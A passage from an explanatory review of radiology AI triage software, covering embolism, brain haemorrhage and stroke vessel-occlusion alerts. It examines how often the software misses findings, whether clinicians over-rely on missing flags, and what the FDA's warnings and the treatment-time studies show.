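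Hospital time pressure also differs from a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the number of cases waiting. A countdown gives every image the same ten seconds, whereas a radiologist with a backlog can choose which scans to hurry through, and unflagged scans are an obvious choice. In the German screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that an AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Mammograms tagged as normal may simply be easier to read, so the difference doesn't prove over-reliance, but it is what one would expect if radiologists save time on scans the AI has tagged as normal.

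### Relief, alerts and higher volume

Triage software could reduce time pressure, although it doesn't reduce the number of scans to read. A radiologist who knows that likely emergencies will move to the front of the queue has less reason to rush through other scans to reach them, and ward doctors may phone less often to ask about urgent results.

AI that marks images can slow reading. According to AuntMinnie, readers in an experiment by Taib and colleagues took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. A triage flag adds no marks to inspect, but it may interrupt a radiologist who is reading another scan.

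Radiologists on call already deal with frequent interruptions. According to Health Imaging's *On-call and in-demand*, a scan that takes five minutes to read has a 37% chance of being interrupted, which implies an interruption about every 11 minutes. On the busiest shift in the six-minute example, with 9.5 scans an hour, the software would add about 1.7 flags an hour, half of them false alarms. If the radiologist has to respond to every flag immediately, interruptions would increase by nearly a third.

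About 1.3 of those flags would arrive while the radiologist was reading an unflagged scan. If each added two minutes, as the first phone call did in Drew and colleagues' experiment, the radiologist would lose most of the three spare minutes they have each hour, and the queue would become far longer. The delay is probably shorter for a six-minute scan than for the complex scans in that experiment, and radiologists may get used to the alerts. Even so, short interruptions could still be harmful in a department with very little spare time.

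The number of flags depends heavily on what the software checks. In the Chicago department, where the program would have flagged only about 1 scan in 200, one would have appeared about every seven working hours. A hospital that runs many programs, or one program on a narrow queue, will have far more flags. Urgent cases can also be stressful in themselves. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, lists among the causes of stress the rising number of urgent scans, such as those for acute stroke, that interrupt other work.

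Hospitals may also respond to the software by giving each radiologist more scans. Workloads were already rising steeply before triage software became common. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that the on-call workload grew fourfold between 2006 and 2020. In the six-minute example, going from 8 to 9.5 scans an hour hardly changes the wait for a flagged scan but makes the wait for an unflagged one almost five times as long. A manager who tracks only how quickly radiologists read flagged scans could therefore think the increase was safe, even though the radiologists would be under much more pressure to hurry through the unflagged ones.

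## What do hospital records show about findings the software did not flag?

Experiments on AI errors last a few hours, while hospital records cover years of triage software use, along with patients' later scans and deaths. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses such records to study a large US health system that introduced software for pulmonary embolism. It covers 117,063 CT scans of the lung arteries, signed off by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

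When the software detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview image and a heat map of the suspicious area. An unflagged scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator, which is an explicit negative like the "Cancer Absent" messages in Patterson and Kunar's experiments.

### Emboli without a flag

The researchers had both an AI result and a diagnosis for 53,880 scans. The scan counts below are rounded.

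| | Radiologist diagnosed an embolism | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.9% (4,810) | 1.7% (940) | 10.7% |
| Unflagged | 1.6% (850) | 87.8% (47,290) | 89.3% |

Radiologists diagnosed an embolism on 10.5% of these scans, and about 15% of those diagnoses (1.6/10.5) were on unflagged scans, so they were clearly still looking for embolisms when the software flagged nothing. But doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected an embolism, which gave the radiologists a good reason to look for one whether or not the software flagged the scan. The records don't show whether radiologists also find unflagged diseases that nobody asked them to look for. They also leave out the roughly 9,000 scans taken after adoption that had no AI result.

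Some of the 850 diagnoses may have been wrong. About 48 patients whose embolism only the radiologist had diagnosed were scanned again within 30 days, and in 54% of them neither the radiologist nor the AI found an embolism the second time. The first diagnoses may still have been right, because clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found an embolism the first time, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

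Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues average radiologists' agreement with the software in two ways. When each scan counts equally, radiologists rejected 16.3% of flags and diagnosed an embolism on 1.8% of unflagged scans. When each radiologist counts equally, the figures are 15.9% and 2.8%. The second average is higher for unflagged scans partly because of radiologists who read very few. The 44 with the lowest volumes read only 300 scans in total but carry a quarter of the weight in the average, and they diagnosed an embolism on 5.3% of their unflagged scans.

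The software rarely changed what a radiologist read next. For the median radiologist, the scan was already open in 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived. If the grey indicators came equally late, radiologists usually began their search without knowing the software's result, so a missing flag could influence only the rest of the reading. A study at a hospital where the result is ready before the radiologist opens the scan would better test whether missing flags lead to missed findings.

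Radiologists diagnosed an embolism on 1.8% of unflagged scans during the day and evening and on 1.7% at night. With this many scans, the true rate at night could still be about a fifth lower than in the evening. Time of day is also a crude measure of time pressure, since night shifts can be quiet.

### Did radiologists learn to trust the flags, or stop checking them?

Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and accepted flags with less checking.

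Under either explanation, diagnoses should have increased. If the software kept flagging 10.7% of scans, accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% would add about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans, an increase of almost a fifth. But the diagnosis rate rose only from 10.1% before adoption to 10.25% after it, and the monthly figures show no obvious jump.

The rejection rate may have fallen because the software raised fewer false alarms over time. Updates are common, and *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. The yearly rate is also an unweighted average across sites, so part of the fall could come from small sites that joined later. Someone would have to re-read the accepted flags to distinguish learning from automation bias, because more of the later ones would be false if radiologists had stopped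 checking.

None of this directly concerns unflagged scans, where the share with a diagnosed embolism stayed at 2–3% throughout. That share should have fallen if radiologists had gradually come to rely on the grey indicator. This is mildly reassuring, but reliance that began on the first day and never changed wouldn't show up in the average. The median radiologist's rate did fall steadily, which could be a sign of growing reliance. It could also be noise, because a radiologist who reads 30 unflagged scans in a year and diagnoses an embolism on 1.8% of them on average has a 58% chance of diagnosing none.

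Comparing the years before and after adoption also doesn't show whether radiologists missed more emboli on unflagged scans, because extra emboli found on flagged scans could offset those misses. The patients changed too, with 56% of scans coming from emergency departments before adoption and 75% after.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, though they describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The increase is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths within 90 days also rose, from 7.05% to 7.73%, while deaths within a year hardly changed. The COVID-19 pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients are more plausible explanations than the software, but these records can't support the claim that patients were no worse off.

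### Misses that count as correct negatives

If the radiologist's report is the standard, an embolism that both the software and the radiologist miss counts as a correct negative and is included in the 87.8% of scans where they agreed there was no embolism. These missed cases matter most for over-reliance, but the table does not distinguish them from patients who had no embolism.

The next table shows how much could have been missed in scans the software did not flag, assuming that all the radiologists' diagnoses were right and all the flags they rejected were false.

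| Share of agreed negatives that hide an embolism | Hidden emboli | Share of the AI's misses that radiologists found | AI's true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 236 | 78% | 82% |
| 1% | 473 | 64% | 78% |
| 2% | 946 | 47% | 73% |

The hospital records would be the same in all four rows, even though radiologists catch everything the software misses in the first row and overlook more than half of it in the last.

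Over-reliance would even make the software look better. If radiologists began to miss half of the 850 emboli they now find on unflagged scans, those cases would move from "radiologist alone" to "both negative". The software's measured sensitivity would then rise from 85% to 92%.

The standard can also be wrong about flagged scans. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covered 3,316 patients with suspected embolism. Re-reading the scans revealed 60 emboli that the radiologists had not reported, and the software had raised only two false alarms. So some of the 940 rejected flags in the US records were probably real emboli.

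### Ways to find the hidden misses

The most direct way to find what was missed is to have experts re-read a random sample of the scans that everyone called clear, without seeing the AI's result or the original report. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues used a similar method at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025). They ran an Aidoc program on 5,042 old chest CTs that doctors had ordered for reasons other than a suspected embolism. Two radiologists then read all 93 flagged scans and 106 random unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. They confirmed 81 of the flagged emboli and found three on unflagged scans.

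From this, the researchers calculated a sensitivity of 96.4% (81/84) for the whole set, which assumes that none of the roughly 4,800 unflagged scans they didn't re-read showed an embolism. If three in 106 is the typical rate for unflagged scans, those scans would show about 138 emboli, and the sensitivity would be about 37%. Three cases are too few for a good estimate, and two of them were unusual (one involved a chronic web, the other a tumour growing into the artery). Even so, the low end of the rate's confidence interval implies about 29 missed emboli and a sensitivity of 74%.

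Follow-up scans can also point to possible misses. In the US embolism records, about 3.5% of patients whose first scan was read as negative by both the radiologist and the AI had another scan within 30 days. About 13% of those repeat scans were read as positive by the radiologist, the AI or both. That figure isn't a miss rate, because patients who return usually still have symptoms, and some will have developed a new clot. But researchers can use the positive repeat scans to choose which first scans to re-read.

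Hospitals can also look for later diagnoses. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use their records of readmissions, deaths and blood thinner prescriptions to study the software's effect on patients. A patient who starts blood thinners a week after a scan read as clear may have had a missed embolism. This method would miss patients who recover without treatment, go to another hospital or die without a diagnosis.

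Any of these methods would also need a comparison with scans from before sites adopted the software. The staggered introduction would help, since radiologists at some sites were still reading without AI when other sites had adopted it.

### Brain haemorrhage software in hospitals

Several hospitals have published results for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. In most of them, nobody independently re-read the unflagged scans.

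Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, examined 8,723 head CTs at a Chicago hospital that used an Aidoc program. The program left 6,894 scans unflagged, and 205 of these, or about one in 34, showed bleeding according to the radiologist's final report. Its sensitivity by the same standard was 88.4%. Because the study used the final report to identify bleeding, a radiologist had found all 205 cases.

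Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, found only two hospital studies of haemorrhage triage that met their standards, Ginat's and one from 2018. They point out that neither looked at the harm from delaying unflagged scans. In the 2018 study, the software missed 26 of 86 haemorrhages, but the radiologists didn't know that it had reordered their queue. A missing flag could therefore delay a diagnosis there but couldn't influence the reading. (The review gives the two programs' miss rates as 7.5% and 11.6%, but the first is a share of all scans. As shares of the haemorrhages, they are 30% and 12%.)

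*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30-day mortality among patients with a brain haemorrhage fell from 27.7% to 17.5% after an Israeli trauma centre introduced triage software. The study included only patients whose final report showed a haemorrhage, so it excluded anyone whose bleed the radiologist missed, along with any harm that followed.

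The mortality figures also leave out patients who died more than 30 days after admission, who should count as survivors because they were alive at 30 days. This exclusion removed 61 of the 289 patients from the earlier year but 23 of the 298 from the later one, presumably because the earlier patients had been followed for two years longer. With everyone included, mortality fell from 21.8% to 16.1%, which could be due to chance (p is about 0.08, without adjustment for other differences). Fewer of the later patients were also taking blood-thinning drugs (29% compared with 42%).

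*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 radiologists checked a random sample of 1,315 head CTs that a British teleradiology company had already reported with the help of a program called qER. The software had left 1,150 of the scans unflagged, and the auditors found haemorrhages on 16 of these, or about one in 72. Nine of the 16 were subarachnoid, most of them tiny, and the auditors described none of the 16 as significant.

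Pettet and colleagues treated the question of how many of those 16 the original radiologists had reported as outside the scope of their study. The company presumably has this number, because it raises a discrepancy whenever an auditor disagrees with a report. The auditors saw the original report and the AI's output before giving their verdict, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing with both.

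### How many would radiologists have missed anyway?

Three studies of haemorrhage software give an idea of what radiologists miss without AI. In the most recent, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm hospital that didn't use any of them. Two radiologists had read each scan at the time. The first, usually a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 haemorrhages, and the second missed eight of those 24. At least one program flagged each of the eight. Without the programs, those eight would have counted as correct negatives.

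In the published counts, the first radiologist found 142 of the 159 haemorrhages (89%) that Aidoc, the best of the three programs, also detected, but only 10 of the 17 (59%) that it missed. If human and AI errors were unrelated, one would expect the radiologist and Aidoc to miss about two of the same haemorrhages, but they both missed the same seven. Some bleeds are hard to see. With only 17 cases the percentages are rough, but they show that a radiologist who never saw the software's flags can still miss a haemorrhage that it did not flag. The true overlap may be larger, because the researchers didn't re-read the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called clear.

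Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, studied 4,946 scans from 18 German hospitals before they adopted Aidoc's software. A neuroradiologist re-read only the 162 scans on which the software and the report disagreed. The reports had missed 29 haemorrhages and the software 33, while both had found 205. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the number missed by both would be about

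29 × 33 / 205 ≈ 5

If they overlapped as much as in Stockholm, it would be nearer 14. The researchers couldn't tell, because they didn't check the 4,579 scans that both had called clear. Twenty-five of the 29 haemorrhages missed in the reports were on scans from evenings, nights and weekends, though those hours make up almost three-quarters of the week.

In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a neuroradiologist at a Sydney hospital re-read all 527 scans in a blind review. The original reports had identified 88% of the haemorrhages, including all 14 subarachnoid haemorrhages. Many of the remaining cases were disagreements about what to call a finding, such as whether a collection of fluid was an old bleed. The software found 92% when the researchers ran it afterwards. A blind review of every scan is therefore possible, at least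 for a few hundred scans, but the radiologists in this study did not see any flags.

### Moscow's 45 missed haemorrhages

The best evidence that radiologists still find what the software misses comes from 67 Moscow hospitals that used three haemorrhage-detection programs from 2022 to 2024. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) had experts re-read 3,409 randomly chosen head CTs, including unflagged ones. The experts identified 1,101 haemorrhages. The programs had missed 45, all of which the radiologists, who could see the AI's results, had reported. The radiologists had missed 12 others, all of which the programs had caught.

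Taken at face value, this is a good result for human reading. The readers missed none of the 45 haemorrhages that the AI missed. Their true miss rate in such cases could still be as high as about 8%, but that would be far better than the performance of the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The absence of joint misses isn't suspicious in itself, because with 12 human misses and 45 AI misses among 1,101 haemorrhages, we would expect only about 0.5 joint misses by chance.

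The Moscow figure of 12 looks suspiciously low. Radiologists there apparently missed 1% of haemorrhages, whereas the miss rate was 11% for reports in Germany, 12% for reports in Sydney and 14% for first readers in Stockholm. The AI may have helped in Moscow, and the bleeds there may have been larger. But the Moscow experts could see both the original report and the AI's result when they decided whether a scan showed bleeding. If neither identified a bleed, an expert had two reasons to agree, and all three could miss a subtle haemorrhage. The researchers also excluded scans on which the experts couldn't agree, which were probably among the hardest.

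Moscow's radiologists also had reason to stay alert because they saw bleeding unusually often. Almost a third of the scans in the sample showed it, compared with 8.5% in the British audit and 4.5% in Stockholm. The radiologists were free to ignore the AI's results, and any who did would not have been relying on them when they found the 45 haemorrhages.

Reading times offer little further reassurance that radiologists search unflagged scans carefully. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a deployment in which radiologists spent about a minute longer than usual on scans where the software had missed a haemorrhage. This might suggest that they searched those scans more carefully, but their reports were again the standard for whether a scan showed a haemorrhage, so the extra minute comes only from cases in which they found the bleed. If a radiologist glanced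 at an unflagged scan and missed a bleed, the scan would count as a correct negative with a short reading time.

### Incident reports

Hospitals, patients and manufacturers can report problems with medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 of these reports, from 2010 to 2023, to AI devices. The vast majority concerned a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, neither of which is used in radiology.

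*From model failure to system harm* cites a separate analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient and 4% described near misses. These percentages don't measure how often AI devices cause harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many times people used the devices safely.

Outside stroke care, there appears to be no public incident report that clearly traces a missed finding to a radiologist's trust in a missing flag. The absence of such reports is weak evidence of safety. To report a case, someone would first have to discover the finding, then learn that the software hadn't flagged it and suspect that the missing flag had influenced the radiologist. They would also have to regard it as a problem with the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted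 MAUDE reports into 27 categories of device problem, one of them for software faults. A program that misses one haemorrhage in ten is working as its maker promised if its stated sensitivity is 90%, and a hospital would more naturally record the miss as the radiologist's error.

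## How can stroke teams come to rely on vessel occlusion alerts?

In stroke care, AI triage software often sends phone alerts to doctors who have no reading queue, such as a neurologist or the specialist who removes the clot. They may act on an alert before a radiologist has reported the scan. When the software raises no alert, the scan still waits for the radiologist, but the stroke team gets no prompt to look at it.

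### From the scanner to the phone

Brain tissue starts to die soon after a clot blocks its artery. In a thrombectomy, an interventionist (a doctor who treats blood vessels from the inside) threads a thin tube through the arteries, usually from the groin, to remove the clot. A trial registration, Veeva's *deep learning enabled endovascular stroke therapy screening in community hospitals*, notes that every minute of delay makes a good outcome less likely, and that a key delay is the wait between the end of the scan and its interpretation.

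*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how four Houston hospitals tried to shorten that delay. Patients with a suspected stroke had a plain head CT, followed immediately by a CT angiogram, in which injected dye shows the arteries. The scanner sent the images to a cloud program, Viz LVO, which returned a result in less than five minutes on average. If the program detected a possible blockage, it alerted the stroke team on their phones, often before the images had reached the hospital's own viewing system. The team could also view the images and message one another about the patient in the app.

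An interventionist can therefore look at the images, and colleagues can start preparing the treatment room, before a radiologist has read the scan. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, radiologists took an average of 31 minutes to report these scans before their hospital introduced a similar program and 22 minutes afterwards. At that pace, a team that acts on an alert that arrives in five minutes can start at least a quarter of an hour earlier than one that waits for the report.

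According to Innolitics, Viz LVO notifies a neurovascular specialist independently of the normal workflow. Under its label, that specialist should view full-quality images on a diagnostic viewer before making care decisions, because the phone images are compressed. The American College of Radiology (2023) warned that in practice the speed of phone alerts can lead teams to bypass the radiologist who should check the result, and that teams may mistake a triage result for a diagnosis.

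### Which arteries does the software check?

An internal carotid artery runs up each side of the neck into the skull, where it supplies much of that side of the brain. Its largest branch is the middle cerebral artery. Doctors call the first stretch of that artery M1 and the branches that follow M2. The basilar artery runs along the brainstem, which controls breathing and consciousness, so a blockage there can be fatal.

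No product in the table below covers every artery in the brain. The first two rows come from Innolitics' *Rapid LVO* and its entry for Viz LVO, and the others come from the FDA's July 2026 clearance file for Rapid VO.

| Product | Arteries named on its US label |
|---|---|
| Rapid LVO (May 2022) | Internal carotid, M1 |
| Viz LVO (October 2022) | End of the internal carotid, M1 |
| Rapid CTA 360 | Internal carotid, M1 to M3, anterior and posterior cerebral, basilar, vertebral |
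| Rapid VO (July 2026) | Internal carotid, M1, M2, basilar |

iSchemaView makes all three Rapid products, and the newest covers fewer arteries than Rapid CTA 360. A doctor who changes hospitals could easily be wrong about which arteries the software checks. iSchemaView also tested Rapid VO with basilar detection switched off, which raised specificity from 90.5% to 92%. If hospitals can also switch it off, their stroke teams need to know whether it is on.

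Many treatable clots lie outside the carotid and M1. Of the 243 patients who had a thrombectomy in the Houston trial, 70 (29%) had a clot in an M2 branch or in the basilar, posterior cerebral or vertebral arteries, none of which appear in Viz LVO's label.

The program does flag some M2 clots anyway. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) compared the program's results with neuroradiologists' reports on 3,851 patients in a large American stroke network during 2021. By its counts, the program flagged 45 of 138 blockages in the nearer part of M2, about a third. Flagging some could mislead a team more than no M2 flags at all, because doctors who have seen the program catch a few M2 clots may assume it checks for them.

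### How many occlusions raise no alert?

The best-known test of this software in ordinary use is *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). It covered consecutive scans of suspected stroke patients at two hospitals, each using a different FDA-cleared product.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
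|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity stated by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity for internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity for all proximal vessels | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no AI result | 79 of 704 (11%) | 20 of 642 (3%) |

The bottom two rows matter most to a stroke team. When Kunst and colleagues counted all the proximal vessels (the larger arteries nearest the heart), both products missed about 40% of the blockages. The American College of Radiology, whose members took part in the study along with FDA researchers, described sensitivity in the larger arteries as similar to what the makers had reported. That is true for hospital B, but at hospital A the product missed about 15% of these blockages instead of the stated 3%.

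Scans with no result make the problem worse. If the 85.3% at hospital A covers only the scans the program processed, and the other scans showed blockages just as often, the program would have raised an alert for only about 76% of all carotid and M1 blockages. Kunst and colleagues also used the original radiology report as the standard, so they didn't count blockages that both the radiologist and the program missed.

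The products have changed since these figures were collected. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested a newer Aidoc program on 3,031 scans from a ten-hospital region in 2024. The program found 64 of 69 large vessel blockages (93%) and 121 of 159 in medium-sized vessels (76%), with only 11 false alerts. The radiologists' reports did about as well, at 87% and 79%. The program caught blockages in 42 scans where the radiologists had missed them, but it gave no valid result for 227 scans (7.5%). The detection rates for both the program and the reports are probably somewhat too high, because experts re-read only the scans that one or the other had called positive or doubtful.

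*RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for smaller vessels. The study tested two products on 176 suspected stroke patients at a Korean hospital. Each found 83% of the blockages overall and at least 94% of those in M1, but in the smaller M2 vessels one found 40% and the other 30%. The M2 percentages are rough because there were only 11 isolated M2 blockages. One of the researchers also works for the maker of JLK LVO.

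RAPID CTA compares how much dye fills the vessels on the two sides of the brain. If other arteries carry blood around the clot, the vessels beyond it still fill, and the two sides can look much the same. JLK LVO uses a neural network instead, but both products missed the same six M2 blockages, mostly short ones or ones with good flow around them, so using both would not have produced an alert for those patients. Lowering the alert threshold catches more blockages but also causes more false alarms. When Ha and colleagues set JLK LVO to find 91% of blockages, its specificity fell from 96% to 80%.

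The maker of Rapid VO reports a sensitivity of 95.6% overall, with 22 of 23 blockages found in M2 and 16 of 19 in the basilar artery (84%). The true sensitivity for basilar blockages could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 95%. The main analysis left out 32 scans with severely narrowed arteries, which software can mistake for blocked ones, and the maker rejected another 19 scans for poor quality. Hospitals can't leave out difficult cases, so the program may do less well in ordinary use.

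The software also still fails to process some scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Comparative AI Study Shows Merits of RapidAI LVO Software in Stroke Detection* reports on a 2025 conference study of 1,525 suspected stroke patients. Viz LVO missed 26% of the blockages, and 23% of those misses came from scans it had failed to process. Rapid VO's file lists patient movement, metal implants, too little dye and missing slices among the conditions that can cause problems. A confused stroke patient may find it hard to lie still, so the scans that fail are unlikely to be a random sample.

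### When no alert comes

A radiologist who sees no flag can still open the scan, but a neurologist on call may have only the lack of a phone alert to go on. A missing alert is as ambiguous as a missing flag, and it has one more possible cause, because Viz LVO users can turn notifications off.

Neurologists will usually learn from experience to take the absence of an alert as a good sign. Of the 3,570 patients without a blockage alert in Karamchandani and colleagues' network, 141 had a blockage in the internal carotid, M1 or nearer part of M2, so a doctor who assumed that no alert meant no such blockage would have been right about 24 times out of 25.

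The program's record also varied widely from month to month. It caught all 24 carotid and M1 blockages in June and July, but missed 6 of 17 in September. With so few cases each month, the variation could be due to chance, but a team that judged the program by its summer results would have been badly prepared for the September misses. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator study, people also checked the automation less after it had performed steadily for a period.

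A rate of one in 25 is an average over everyone the network scanned, including many patients who had not had a stroke. It is far too low for a patient with severe symptoms. Suppose a neurologist examines someone who can't speak or move the right side, and puts the chance of a carotid or M1 blockage at 50%. With the program's sensitivity of 78.2% and specificity of 97%, the odds after no alert are

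1 × (1 − 0.782) / 0.97 ≈ 0.22

which is a probability of about 18%. If the neurologist's 50% also covers the nearer part of M2, where the program does worse, the probability after no alert is about 29%. The program may do better than average on patients this ill, but the risk would still be much too high for the team to stop looking. Karamchandani and colleagues make the same point in words: when symptoms suggest a blockage and no alert comes, someone should still examine the angiogram carefully.

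That advice is easy to follow in a hospital with a neuroradiologist on duty. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal suggests any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do what is best for the patient under severe time pressure. Stroke specialists know the brain's arteries well, he says, but they differ in how closely they look at CT images. To find a small blockage, they must scroll up and down through the slices and trace each branch, which is hard to do on a phone in a brightly lit room.

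Even an inexperienced radiologist can find much of what the software misses. Temmen, Becks and colleagues (2023), in *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, gave the same 100 scans to a program and to five radiologists, two of them trainees. The radiologists found between 78% and 91% of the carotid, M1 and M2 blockages, and the program found 52%. (The abstract gives an average of 87% for the radiologists and 77% for the program, but the program's figure excludes M2 blockages.) Used alone, the program would have missed 11 patients whose clots doctors could have removed. The program took a minute to assess a scan, while radiologists working separately in the clinic took more than six, so a hurried team has a reason to prefer the program.

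Smaller hospitals often have no such reader at night. Many also can't perform thrombectomy, so they must identify the blockage early and refer the patient to a larger centre (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*). An alert can speed this up. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study in which transfers from smaller hospitals became 37 minutes faster after the software was introduced.

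But if the local doctor treats the absence of an alert as a negative result, the referral may wait until a radiologist reports the scan, or may not happen if the radiologist misses the clot too. Karamchandani and colleagues expect the software to help most where expert readers are hardest to reach. In those places, other people are also least likely to notice a missed clot in time.

No one knows how often doctors take the absence of an alert to mean there is no occlusion. In *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a review for specialists, Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues (2025) note a surprising lack of information about how these programs work, how they perform in unbiased real-world settings, and even who uses them.

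### The FDA's letter to stroke teams

On 11 April 2022, the FDA published a letter to health care providers titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. The agency said that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for. It warned that using the software other than as intended could lead to a wrong diagnosis and to injury or death.

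The FDA recommends that providers never use the software in place of a radiologist's interpretation, and that they remember an unflagged scan may still show a blockage. They should also check the label or ask the manufacturer which arteries their product covers. The FDA adds that the software can improve workflow when teams use it as intended.

The letter doesn't name a product or hospital, describe an incident, give a number of reports, or explain what the "information from real-world use" was. The FDA may have known of patients who were harmed, or it may only have seen teams using the alerts as diagnoses. The letter is therefore good evidence that the FDA took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often the risk led to harm.

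Labels changed soon after the FDA's letter. According to Innolitics, Rapid LVO's 2020 label referred only to "Large Vessel Occlusion". Seven weeks after the letter, the FDA cleared a version that named the internal carotid and M1. In October 2022 it cleared a new Viz LVO label that named the arteries, along with an app that showed users the program's limitations. Viz LVO's maker submitted no new performance data because the algorithm was the same. The clearance files don't show whether the FDA had asked for these changes, but the agency wrote in its letter that it was working with makers to inform providers about the design of their products.

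The FDA updated the letter on 26 July 2023 to add Kunst and colleagues' study but left its recommendations unchanged. Three years later, the agency's clearance of Rapid VO again makes clinicians who receive an alert responsible for viewing the full images. That instruction reaches clinicians only through an alert, so it doesn't help patients whose scans trigger none.

No public adverse-event report appears to describe a stroke patient whose clot a team overlooked because the software raised no alert. In its letter, the FDA encouraged providers to report such events, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors. As with missed haemorrhages, doctors may also see no device fault to report, for instance when the clot is in an artery that the label doesn't cover.

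### Eleven minutes sooner

The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is better than the evidence on missed clots. In the Houston trial, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues switched on the alerts at one hospital after another, about six weeks apart, and compared patients treated before and after. They chose the order at random, except that the large academic hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. This design let them separate the effect of the software from the effect of stroke centres' ongoing efforts to improve.

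The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex, stroke severity and differences between hospitals, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (confidence interval about 4 to 18). Treatment times showed no trend within either period, so gradual improvement doesn't explain the result.

The trial did not show that patients recovered better with the software. At 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated before, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Treating patients 11 minutes sooner would leave about 3 in every 100 with less disability, based on the relation between delay and disability that Thompson and colleagues used. A trial of 243 patients is far too small to detect an effect of that size.

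The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, much more than 11 minutes could plausibly account for. The researchers had no clear explanation, though somewhat fewer of the later patients had clots in the internal carotid artery, or brain bleeding after treatment that worsened their symptoms.

Some of the time saved may have had little to do with detecting clots. The hospitals introduced the alerts together with a phone viewer and group messaging, so the trial can't separate their effects. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that people may have worked faster because their coworkers could now follow the case.

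*Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the trial, supports the idea that communication matters. Among 101 of the trial's patients, each additional message per patient in a hospital's weekly average was associated with treatment 2.6 minutes sooner. The number of people using the app made no clear difference. The link with messages is only just statistically significant, and well-organised teams may both write more and work faster. But if messaging does speed up treatment, a team that only waits for the app's alerts will gain less than one that uses it to discuss patients.

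Most other studies also find that treatment gets faster. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* combined 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to treatment fell by half a standard deviation. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 in a Swedish region that adopted a different product. But many of these studies compare one period with the next, and Devlin, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *VALIDATE* that critics have faulted earlier studies for their design and small size.

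However, faster reports don't always lead to faster treatment. In the study where radiologists' reports came nine minutes sooner, patients weren't treated any faster, and after adjustment, patients from before the software was introduced had milder symptoms when they left hospital. The study can't show that the software harmed anyone, because it included only 105 treated patients and didn't assign them at random.

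### Patients the studies don't count

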